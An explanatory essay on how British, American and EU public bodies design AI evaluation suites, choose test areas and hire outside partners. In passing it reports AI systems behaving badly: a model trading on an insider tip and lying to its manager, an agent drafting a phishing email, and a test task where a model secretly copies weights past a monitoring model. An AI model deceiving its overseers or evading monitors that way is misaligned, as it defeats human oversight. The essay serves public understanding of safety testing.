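# How governments build AI evaluation suites for misuse, societal impact and safeguards

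## What a government evaluation suite is and who builds one

An AI evaluation suite is a maintained collection of tests that an evaluator can rerun on each new AI model, along with a method for grading the answers and baseline scores for comparison. Companies and universities have long used such collections to compare how well AI systems read, code or calculate. Governments began using them in 2023 to find out whether an advanced model could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a chemical or biological weapon (misuse), how it affects people who use it in good faith (societal impact), and how well its built-in protections hold against a user who tries to get past them (safeguards).

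The three most important public bodies here are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the new name CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office. They examine models from private companies. Most of these are large language models, which produce text and increasingly act as agents that use software tools over many steps.

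In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, AISI's then director and its chief technology officer, describe its first twelve months. They speak of "suites" because AISI combines several methods, since no single test settles whether a model is dangerous.

### The parts of a suite

A suite consists of tasks, a scaffold, a grader, a human baseline and a reporting rule. An invented school chemistry question is enough to show how these parts turn a model's answer into a score.

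The task reads: "A bottle holds salt water at 5 moles per litre. Explain how to make 250 millilitres at 0.2 moles per litre." Dilution doesn't change the amount of salt, so if V is the volume taken from the bottle, 5 × V = 0.2 × 250, which gives V = 10 millilitres. The correct procedure is to take that amount and add water until the total reaches 250 millilitres.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It sends the question, sets the number of attempts, collects the answer and may supply a calculator. The scaffold hardly matters for a dilution problem, but it matters a great deal when the model must work through a simulated computer network. In that case it provides the model's tools and memory, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak.

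Suppose the model answers, "Add 10 millilitres from the bottle to 250 millilitres of water." A grading program that searches for "10 millilitres" marks this correct. A chemist with a written rubric does not, because the final volume is 260 millilitres, which makes the solution slightly too weak, at about 0.19 moles per litre. A second language model using the same rubric should agree with the chemist, but somebody has to check that it does.

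Suppose also that the model tries the task ten times and gets it right eight times. Its score is 0.8 if the reporting rule takes the average, and 1 if the rule counts any task the model solves at least once. The average roughly shows what an ordinary user gets from one try. The "at least once" score is closer to what a patient user can get, provided that user can recognise the right answer. This condition matters a lot for misuse, because a novice often can't tell which answer is right.

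The next step is to compare the model with people. Suppose the model makes one attempt at each of 100 such items and gets 71 right. Nobody can tell whether that is a good score until people of stated skill have tried the same items under stated conditions. If graduate students with an hour and a web browser get 65, the model seems to be ahead, but with only 100 items, sampling error alone is about nine points either way. It would be sensible to report that margin next to the score.

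Evaluators do not always have all five parts. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an early project with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose experts divided a cyber-attack into discrete tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. The project had no baseline of people working without a model, so AISI concluded only that there may be a limited number of tasks on which the models available then could make a novice more capable.

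A fixed set of questions lets evaluators compare models over time. AISI put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60%. The increase is more informative than either score alone because the questions stayed the same.

A government's reporting rule also covers who may see what. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and publishes only a selection of results. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and firms, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to tests in wide circulation, so a government needs questions that no model has been exposed to. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and his firm had just built a 600-question chemistry set with the American centre, but a model trained on the questions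 can indeed score well without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Keeping questions secret, however, prevents outsiders from checking the test.

### Five techniques

AISI's 2024 document lists four evaluation techniques and treats safeguards as an area of testing. In practice, safeguard tests have their own methods and work as a fifth technique.

- **Automated question sets** put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers by machine or against a rubric. They are broad, quick and shallow, and AISI uses them to decide where to look harder.
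- **Agent tasks** give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a flaw in a practice computer system, and record how far it gets.
- **Expert red teaming** puts specialists in front of the model for long, open-ended sessions in which they probe for dangerous abilities or weak protections. The question-set results tell them where to start.
- **Human uplift studies** compare people who have an AI system with people who have only existing tools such as web search. Ilott and Leung liken them to randomised controlled trials, with novices or computer science undergraduates standing in for the people who might misuse a model.
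- **Safeguard tests** measure how much skill and time a user needs to get forbidden help out of a model.

Roughly speaking, evaluators use the simpler methods to decide where to apply the more demanding ones. A question set is easy to rerun on every new model, but a high score shows only that the model can produce the right text, and a person may still be unable to use it. An uplift study measures directly whether people can use the model's help, but it needs participants, supervision and time, and the model tested may no longer be the newest when the results are ready.

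Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections work, while the other techniques mostly measure what the model can do. Refusals spoil capability measurements, which is why, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the American centre versions with reduced or no safeguards. Safeguard tests need the protections switched on, as they are for public users. Capability and protection need separate scores because a model's capability doesn't determine how well it is protected.

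### How the institutes began

The British government started first, with a small unit called the Frontier AI Taskforce, in mid-2023. That November, the government hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the third progress report by the body's chair, records two results of the summit. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and the prime minister turned the Taskforce into a longer-term AI Safety Institute.

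Testing was still limited. The Taskforce opened the summit with demonstrations, some of which outside groups had produced independently. AISI later wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to present robust evaluation research.

Two documents from February 2024 set out the programme that followed. Hogarth's report, dated 5 February, named four areas of testing (misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards) and said that pre-deployment testing had begun. It also said AISI had over 20 partner organisations, double the number in his previous report. AISI's own paper, published four days later, gave the figure as 22. AISI then had about two dozen researchers, and its partners' skills affected what it could test, because it limited its first agenda to serious and plausible risks for which it had the skills in-house or could find a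 partner that did.

By its first anniversary, AISI had evaluated 16 models, according to Ilott and Leung, and had released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

The American body has had three names. President Biden's administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

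That last change dates from about 30 September 2026. The date is inferred from update stamps on NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* and its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which show when the pages were last edited, not when the change was decided. The probable reason is an executive order from President Trump that renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, describes NASA's hurry to comply with the order. Evaluations that the centre published before the change carry the name CAISI.

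### Legal footing

What separates the three bodies in law is what happens when a developer says no.

| | AISI | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, US Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Basis for testing | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement | EU AI Act |
| If a developer refuses | No power to compel | No power to compel | The Commission can demand access and impose fines |

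AISI describes itself as a secondary check on what companies do and "not a regulator". In late 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they thought would give it power and independence. AISI still describes itself as a research organisation inside a government department. Companies let it test leading models before release, and it says that it supports their decisions on safety.

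CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST directs it towards "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its remit is wider than AISI's in that it includes assessing foreign systems for hidden vulnerabilities and malign influence, but narrower in that it leaves out the everyday effects of AI on its users, which AISI counts as societal impact.

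The centre's independence is in some doubt. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the findings. Others think that moving closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money, a reasonable argument for such a small body. Both views could be right, because a test can gain readers in government while losing credibility outside it. Earlier reporting adds to the doubt about independence. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three senior officials there.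 Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the administration had completed a framework for testing advanced models without disclosing the text or the metrics.

The European case is different in kind because the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.

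Under the Act, the Office may evaluate a model itself when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or when the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists. It may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can request access through the model's programming interface or to the source code, and a company that withholds access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

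Having legal power does not make an evaluator good at writing tests, however. AISI and CAISI built up their experience without the power to compel anyone. They rely on the goodwill of the companies they test, which those companies can withdraw. The EU can compel companies, but its powers are too new for anyone to know how well they work in a dispute.

### Why a suite cannot certify a model

AISI has consistently said that its results are not a seal of approval. In its 2024 paper, it says that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that it gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy. Ilott and Leung write that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model.

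This is partly institutional caution, but the reasons are mostly scientific. AISI pointed out that safety testing had virtually no agreed standards and that its own tests did not cover every risk. Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. A model that completes a dangerous task is clearly able to do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with a clumsy prompt, a weak scaffold or too few attempts. Someone with more patience might later succeed with the same model. A good result therefore means that a particular team, with particular tools and limited time, did not find the danger it was looking for. The company still decides whether to release the model, and AISI disclaims responsibility for that decision.

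## How test areas are chosen

No public body can test a model for everything it might do, so evaluators begin with a short list of areas. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained its list in two documents from 2024: the February paper on its approach, and *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which looks back on the institute's first year. Together they contain five criteria for choosing areas.

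### The criteria

AISI generally concentrated on critical risks with the greatest potential for harm. It decided which risks were critical by drawing on the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a broad survey of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

A risk must also be plausible, which rules out disasters that nobody can connect to anything a model does. Plausibility changes as models improve. For the 2023 summit, AISI worked with the research group METR to show an AI agent trying to trick a volunteer student into giving up login details. The agent researched its target and drafted the email, but couldn't finish setting up an account to send it from. AISI concluded that agents at the time regularly got stuck and were not yet fully autonomous. The scenario deserves more attention once agents can complete such tasks reliably.

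Government expertise also informs the choice of test areas, especially in national security. A state evaluator can use secret information about who wants to cause harm and the obstacles they face. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among the partners that help the institute understand existing threats.

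AISI also tries not to duplicate work done elsewhere. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, describes AISI's work as research that universities and companies cannot do or are not doing.

The remaining criterion is whether evaluators have the skills to test an area, either in-house or through a partner. This is unrelated to how dangerous the area is, and AISI acknowledged in February 2024 that its first agenda left out other risks. It planned to survey those risks and build the capacity to study them.

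AISI attaches no weights to the five criteria, so somebody has to make a judgement when they conflict. For example, a serious risk may lie outside the government's expertise, or companies may already test for it thoroughly.

### The four areas against the criteria

Misuse has the strongest case for government testing. In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) limited its misuse testing to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence, because both could cause large-scale harm. Governments also hold more secret knowledge about these subjects than about any others. Developers test for the same dangers, so some work is duplicated, but AISI considers an independent check on companies' claims a benefit in itself.

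The early evidence on plausibility was mixed. AISI found that models and web search often gave users broadly the same information. In some cases a model could also coach a user or work out why something had failed, which a search engine can't do. But models were often wrong, so they might make a novice less capable. For cyber attacks, AISI could ask Trail of Bits to break an attack into stages.

The case for testing **societal impacts** is that a popular model may give similar bad advice to millions of people, even though one piece of bad advice does little damage compared with a biological attack. Governments have no obvious secret knowledge in this area, and universities already study bias and persuasion, but AISI did have the staff. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, led the work with a team that included behavioural and social scientists. At first the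 area covered how talking to a model affects people and what tasks they use it for. *Early lessons* puts more weight on psychological risks, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs. That shift suits the team's skills, though AISI doesn't give this as the reason.

**Autonomous systems** covers agents that might copy themselves online, deceive people or build models more capable than themselves. The harm could be extreme, but in early 2024 most of the evidence came from demonstrations. In one, AISI's partner Apollo Research put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model acted on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. AISI cautioned that this single example did not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use. The area therefore met the criteria of scale and available partners,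 but the plausibility of the harm was still uncertain.

**Safeguards** fit the criteria less neatly because they are protections against harm rather than a kind of harm. They are included because they affect how much of a model's dangerous capability the public can use. A weak safeguard matters much more on a model with dangerous capabilities than on one without them.

### From an area to a test

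An area such as cyber offence is too broad to test directly. Evaluators first need a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a given actor could use a capability to cause a given harm. They then identify the barriers that stop that actor today and write tasks to test whether an AI model helps the actor overcome them. Finally, they set a capability threshold, the level at which some protective action should follow. The AI Security Institute argues that nobody can turn test results into an assessment of risk without rigorous risk modelling.

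Take an invented novice who wants to forge concert tickets. He must find out what a genuine ticket looks like, buy suitable paper, print a ticket that passes the scanner, and sell it without getting caught. Suppose his chances at the four steps are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the steps are independent, his chance of succeeding at all of them is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004,

or four in a thousand.

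Suppose he now has an AI model that describes the ticket slightly better than a web search does, which raises his first chance from 0.5 to 0.6. His overall chance rises by 20%, to 0.0048. If the model instead helps him work out why his printing keeps failing and doubles his third chance from 0.2 to 0.4, his overall chance doubles to 0.008. The test should therefore probe the third step, even though a quiz on ticket design would be easier to write.

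Raising the chance of success at one step raises the overall chance in the same proportion. No chance can exceed 1, so perfect help could at most double the overall chance at the first step, multiply it by five at the third, and multiply it by ten at the last. The last step, selling the tickets, is therefore the hardest, but a chatbot probably can't do much to keep the seller from getting caught outside a stadium. The best step to test is one that is hard for the actor and that a model could plausibly make easier.

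#### Where the steps are not independent

Multiplying the chances of completing each step gives the correct chance of completing them all if each is measured among people who have completed the earlier steps. But evaluators often test the steps separately, and the result can then be wrong because people who are good at one step tend to be good at others.

Suppose half of all would-be forgers are skilled. Skilled forgers have a 0.8 chance of completing the first step and a 0.35 chance of completing the third, while the rest have chances of 0.2 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.2, whose product is 0.1. But the share of people who would complete both steps is half of 0.8 × 0.35 plus half of 0.2 × 0.05, which is 0.145. With the other two steps unchanged, the overall chance is 0.0058, which is 45% higher than the simple calculation gave.

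A model can also help with several steps at once. If it raises the chance of success at each of the four steps by 20%, the overall chance slightly more than doubles, even though no single test result looks alarming.

How much a model helps also depends on persistence, because a forger who fails to print a good ticket can try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.2 chance of success and the model raises that to 0.4, the chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts rises from about 0.67 to about 0.92. The model doubles the chance for someone who tries once but increases it by only about 37% for someone who tries five times. The barrier worth testing therefore depends on which actor the evaluator has in mind.

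The forger may also be able to bypass some steps. If he has an independent 0.1 chance of getting a ready-made fake from an acquaintance, which would let him skip both the paper and the printing, his overall chance rises from 0.004 to about 0.0086 without any AI. Engineers represent such alternatives with fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure and branch back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The AI Security Institute has adapted this method from the nuclear and aviation industries for its work on autonomous systems.

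The calculation also leaves out how many people try. A thousand forgers who each have a 0.004 chance of success produce four successes on average, as do two thousand forgers with half that chance. A model that saves time may increase the number of attempts without making anyone more skilful. This is one reason *Early lessons* recommends testing for efficiency gained through automation as well as for specialist skill.

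#### Risk models in practice

Evaluators rarely have reliable probabilities for real attacks, so they use risk models mostly to decide what to test. For cyber misuse, the AI Security Institute identifies harmful scenarios with government security experts, works out which capabilities an AI model would need for each, and considers how much expertise a person would need to draw them out. In its 2025 agenda, it planned to find out which capabilities were most likely to be bottlenecks. For criminal misuse, it planned to break its risk models into "load bearing activities", the ones where help from an AI model would increase the risk most.

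Its work on autonomous systems shows most fully how tasks follow from a risk model. The team starts with a broad ability that could lead to a loss of control, divides it into narrower abilities, some of which depend on others, and writes tasks for each. It produced 50 tasks this way to test whether a model could replicate itself across the internet. In one of them, a model has to secretly copy another model's weights (the numbers that make it work) out of a system while doing a legitimate job, as a second model monitors it for suspicious behaviour.

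Dividing up an ability in this way makes gaps easier to see, but tests will still miss any sub-ability that isn't listed. The AI Security Institute found that the same model's performance varied greatly between cyber domains, so evaluators can't infer from a low score in one domain that the model is weak in the others. It also recommends that tests imitate the actor in the risk model. If that actor is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and evaluators could take them from recordings of real novices using AI.

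Some steps are too dangerous to test, so evaluators have to use a safer substitute. They then need evidence that performance on the substitute correlates with the ability to do the real step. For the ticket forger, printing an invented voucher might be a fair substitute, but a written exam on printing probably would not be.

A threshold for that example might be that novices with the model get a voucher past the scanner at least 40% of the time, compared with 20% for novices with only web search. Setting the figure before the test prevents anyone from changing it once the result is known. AISI's long-term goal is to give every threshold its own set of evaluations and to define beforehand which results would count as crossing it. It also wants tests that give partial credit, because a pass or fail can't show that a model is getting close to the threshold.

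In *Early lessons*, AISI said it had only begun this work. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU had agreed that governments should help define thresholds, but AISI still saw a need for a shared standard on where to set them and what a developer should do after crossing one. Outsiders can see which areas AISI tests, but they can't check whether it is testing the right barriers, because a detailed risk model may contain sensitive information about methods and people.

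### The European route

In the EU, choosing test areas is part of enforcing a law. The AI Office has to assess whether general-purpose models pose systemic risks across the Union, and in 2025 the Commission sought contractors to help. The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* has a separate lot for each of five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, usually shortened to CBRN
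- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, a loose term for harms that arise from the way people and institutions use a technology

A sixth lot covers software for testing agents. The whole tender was worth about €9 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

For each of the five risks, the contractor holds several risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office. The workshops produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and matching thresholds, which then guide the evaluation work. The contractor builds new tests that stay private to the Commission and fits existing public tests into the same framework. AISI has instead developed tests and risk models side by side, using each to correct the other.

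The European sequence makes it easier to explain why a test exists. It also gives contractors a lot of influence, since the firm that helps set a threshold may then write the test for it. One argument for this is that people who understand a scenario should be good at writing tasks for it. But if they have misunderstood the scenario, the threshold and the test will probably contain the same mistake. The AI Office's staff attend the workshops and can object if they know enough to notice, but that expertise may be hard to find. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reports that Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned that shortages of money and talent would make the AI Act hard to enforce.

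The EU's thresholds could also matter more than AISI's, because the Commission has enforcement powers. A company told to restrict its model would have good reason to challenge the scenario behind the demand.

### The American route

The American centre focuses on "demonstrable" risks to national security. This is stricter than AISI's "plausible", because an evaluator must be able to show the risk, not just describe a believable path to harm. Cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons meet this standard more easily than slower or more speculative harms. NIST lists cyber, chemical and biological risks only as examples, however, so the centre can add others.

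The centre's partners also suggest a focus on national security. NIST tells it to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that when the centre signed new testing agreements in May 2026, it also renegotiated earlier ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

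The centre must also assess the state of international competition in AI, and in 2026 it examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST expects the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. The centre therefore measures the risks of an industry whose interests it also promotes. This is a reason to want independent checks on its results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

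NIST has not dropped bias as a topic altogether. One of the six working groups in its separate consortium of outside organisations deals with bias and the limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium has kept almost no public record of its work, so it is hard to tell how much work on bias this involves.

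### How Britain's priorities moved

AISI has changed its areas several times since February 2024.

| Subject | February 2024 | May 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Part of misuse | Dual-use science | Absent from the public examples |
| Cyber-attack | Part of misuse | Cyber misuse | Cyber misuse |
| Crime | None | Criminal misuse | Absent from the public examples |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems, with research on control and alignment | Autonomy, control and alignment |
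| People and society | Societal impacts | Human influence, societal resilience | Human influence, societal resilience |
| Protections | Safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Safeguards |

In the first year of the AI Security Institute (AISI), its societal impacts team began to consider whether AI could enable criminal misuse and destabilise society. By May 2025, criminal misuse was a separate test area, and AISI had built a set of requests for technical help with crimes. Some were plainly harmful, while others also had innocent uses. AISI gave many rewordings of these requests to various models, and a second model sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The test measured only how readily models complied, so AISI planned studies with human participants to find out whether the models' help would make a criminal more successful.

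The larger change came in February 2025, when the institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). techUK describes a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security. The agenda that followed in May named six risk domains. Bias is not among them, and AISI does not give a reason for leaving it out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later described the domains the institute had tested since 2023 as "critical to national security and public safety".

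Career advice is a small example of how AISI's focus changed. In 2024 AISI tested whether a model gave teenagers different career advice depending on their sex and their parents' jobs. The 2025 agenda still covers career advice, under human influence, but AISI now asks whether the advice improves or harms the user's wellbeing. A model could do well on the newer test and still steer richer and poorer teenagers towards different jobs.

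The same agenda introduced societal resilience, which covers over-reliance on AI, labour market disruption and failures in critical infrastructure. Much of this work consists of interviews, case studies and data on how organisations use AI, because testing a model alone cannot measure how a society depends on it.

By late 2026 AISI listed seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and control means preventing it from causing harm even if it doesn't. The list omits chemistry and biology, but this is weak evidence that AISI has dropped them, since it had already declined to publish details of its dual-use science work in 2025. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a separate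 AI Biosecurity Lab, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Loss of control has become a much more prominent test area. AFP connects the new funding to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. In November, AISI warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI added that it was highly uncertain whether capabilities would outrun people's ability to control them. In 2024 this area depended on staged demonstrations, but the incidents of 2026 make it far easier to justify under AISI's plausibility test.

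### Do politics and expertise steer the list?

Critics say that a government's test areas reflect its politics and the experts it happens to have. There is truth in both charges.

AISI says that its programme has changed with "government and international priorities" as well as with AI capabilities and risks. Government influence is more direct in the United States. Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the testing centre, about six months before the plan to move three of its staff there became public. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. American politics can also affect Britain's tests by limiting access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping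 New AI Security Plans* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had for a time kept testers outside the United States from examining frontier models, and that AISI had resumed testing.

Evaluators' expertise can narrow the list of test areas in a less obvious way. If evaluators choose areas in which they already have skills, they will tend to find risks there, and those findings will support further hiring in the same areas. Areas without specialists produce no alarming results, partly because nobody tests them.

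AISI replies that a small public body should work where it can add most, and that it revises its list as it gathers evidence from government, society and national security. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer in 2025, said AISI published the agenda to explain its choices and encourage other researchers to take up the work, techUK reported. AISI has also entered new fields, such as societal resilience, so its original skills did not permanently determine the list.

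This is a good defence of the work on weapons and cyber-attacks, where a state has information that others lack, but it is less convincing on bias. Existing university research on bias would not explain dropping it, because universities also study persuasion, which AISI kept. AISI's own 2024 results didn't suggest that bias was a solved problem either. The published criteria therefore don't fully explain why AISI dropped bias and kept persuasion. The government's turn towards security most likely explains the rest.

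## How outside partners are hired and what they deliver

In Britain, once the evaluator has chosen which barriers to test, an outside partner often writes the tasks. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has hired security firms, consultancies, non-profits and a university company to help build the suite. DSIT leaves anything sensitive out of its public contract notices, but some list in detail what the partner had to deliver.

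### Why evaluators buy in work

Governments hire outside partners mainly because specialists are scarce. It is hard to find someone who can build a convincing copy of a power company's network, or a laboratory that will let novices do experiments there. A small public body can't keep all these people on its payroll, and it needs some of them for only a few months.

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If 40 people were split equally among the five risks in the EU's tender, each risk would have eight, and they have other duties. Hiring more is difficult. Kai Zenner warned of a talent shortage, which he attributes partly to technology companies paying better than EU governments, the Future of Life Institute reports.

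Hiring a contractor can also be faster than recruiting staff. In October 2024 the department hired a firm to run a fund for outside tests, because AISI needed "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). Bids closed on 9 October and the contract began twelve days later, sooner than most government departments could recruit a single specialist.

AISI also needs secret tasks that no model was trained on, so it has to pay someone to write new ones. DSIT (2024), for example, ordered "structured non-public capture-the-flag scenarios", which are practice hacking challenges where the solver must find a hidden piece of text. The supplier knows the tasks it writes and could leak them, so the contract has to control that risk.

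### How Britain buys

The simplest way to hire a partner is to approach only one. In February 2024, DSIT gave Pattern Labs, a small security company registered in the United States, a £195,434 contract for cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice. DSIT stated in *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) that only Pattern Labs could supply these services, "owing to technical reasons", but did not explain those reasons.

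Many later contracts came through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that new firms can join at any time. The department invites firms on the list to bid, or buys from one directly, on largely preset terms. Pattern Labs won a second contract this way in September 2024, for £459,000 over nine months. It had to plan a whole suite of cyber tests and argue that the plan was comprehensive (DSIT, 2024). It also had to design sets of questions, justify them, advise on their use and comment on other tests that the department produced.

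Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, won £545,000 for a set of capture-the-flag tests of the individual capabilities a model would need to carry out an attack (DSIT, 2025). RAND Europe, a policy research institute, won £692,955 to measure how much AI helps people of varying skill with attack scenarios that AISI had prioritised (DSIT, 2025). For safeguards, DSIT paid the London AI company Faculty £298,630 to extend AISI's threat models and its catalogue of attacks and protections (DSIT, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, 2024).

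Imperial College Projects, a company owned by Imperial College London, won the £210,281 contract for the laboratory trial in August 2024 through a separate list for research studies. Under the design in DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), groups with different levels of biology expertise would do a laboratory task with help from web search, a leading language model or a human expert. Imperial had to work out the details in close consultation with AISI.

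The consultancy Deloitte won two contracts for chemistry and biology. In July 2024 DSIT bought a suite of automated benchmarks from it for £400,000, again through the AI list. A £950,000 contract followed in February 2025, after a competition open to any firm. The deliverables in DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) include questions or tasks, grading rubrics, expert human baselines and grading by experts. AISI agreed to give detailed guidance on each. DSIT expected Deloitte to subcontract the wet-lab studies, which made up about 9% of the second contract's value, or £85,500.

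The original invitation, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), also asked for help with calibrating automatic graders and for compliance tests, which measure how readily a model goes along with harmful requests. It limited all of AISI's biological evaluation research to peaceful applications of biology. The open competition took six months from invitation to contract, and the work was due to last another twelve, with a possible six-month extension. A developer can release several models in that time.

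The fund for outside tests differed by putting an intermediary between AISI and the test writers. Smarter Society, a small British firm, received a £2.3 million contract to administer the fund for about five months. DSIT had allowed for up to £5.3 million. It did not publish how the money was split between the test writers and Smarter Society's own work. An intermediary lets AISI reach small research groups without negotiating with each one, but makes it harder for outsiders to see who wrote a given test.

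By 2025 the department wanted something closer to a standing partner. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) confirms that Rethink Priorities' British arm won that contract on 1 July for £5 million, up from an initial estimate of £2.5 million. The department gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value (the wider benefit to society) 10%. If each were scored out of 100, a ten-point lead on quality would be worth seven points overall, and a rival would need a 35-point lead on price to cancel it out. These weights are sensible for AISI, because badly built tasks are of little use even at a low price.

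### The American agreements

The American centre, then called CAISI, bought its chemical and biological benchmarks through basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future work without committing the agency to buy any. The agency issues an order when it needs something.

NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists five organisations that received agreements in August 2025: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The first period lasted a year, and NIST can add up to four more years. The same document puts the ceiling for the whole arrangement at $3 million, which the five organisations probably share. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* shows about $331,800 committed to SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological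 threats, during the first year.

An agency can place an order quickly under such an agreement without paying five firms to wait. But the firms can't plan on steady work, so they may be reluctant to hire scarce specialists, and the agreement may do little to increase the supply of experts.

The centre can also draw on expertise in the defence, energy and intelligence agencies without buying it. As far as the public record shows, Britain's DSIT relies more on contracts for this kind of work.

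### The European lots

The Future of Life Institute valued the EU's six-lot tender at €9.08 million in spring 2025, and the European Commission listed an estimate of €9.33 million that July. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides part of the smaller figure into €1.8 million for CBRN risks, €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for loss of control. That leaves about €3.5 million for manipulation, sociotechnical risks and the software for testing agents.

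The European Commission asked the contractors for each risk to provide risk models, tests, and a standard procedure and reporting template for assessments. They must also brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and methods, and run red teaming or uplift studies on request. The scope of the work varies by lot.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium for CBRN risks (Lot 1). FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes how the work is divided.

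| Organisation | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Lead | AI safety research and red teaming |
| SecureBio | Member | Biological threats |
| SaferAI | Member | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Evaluation engineering |

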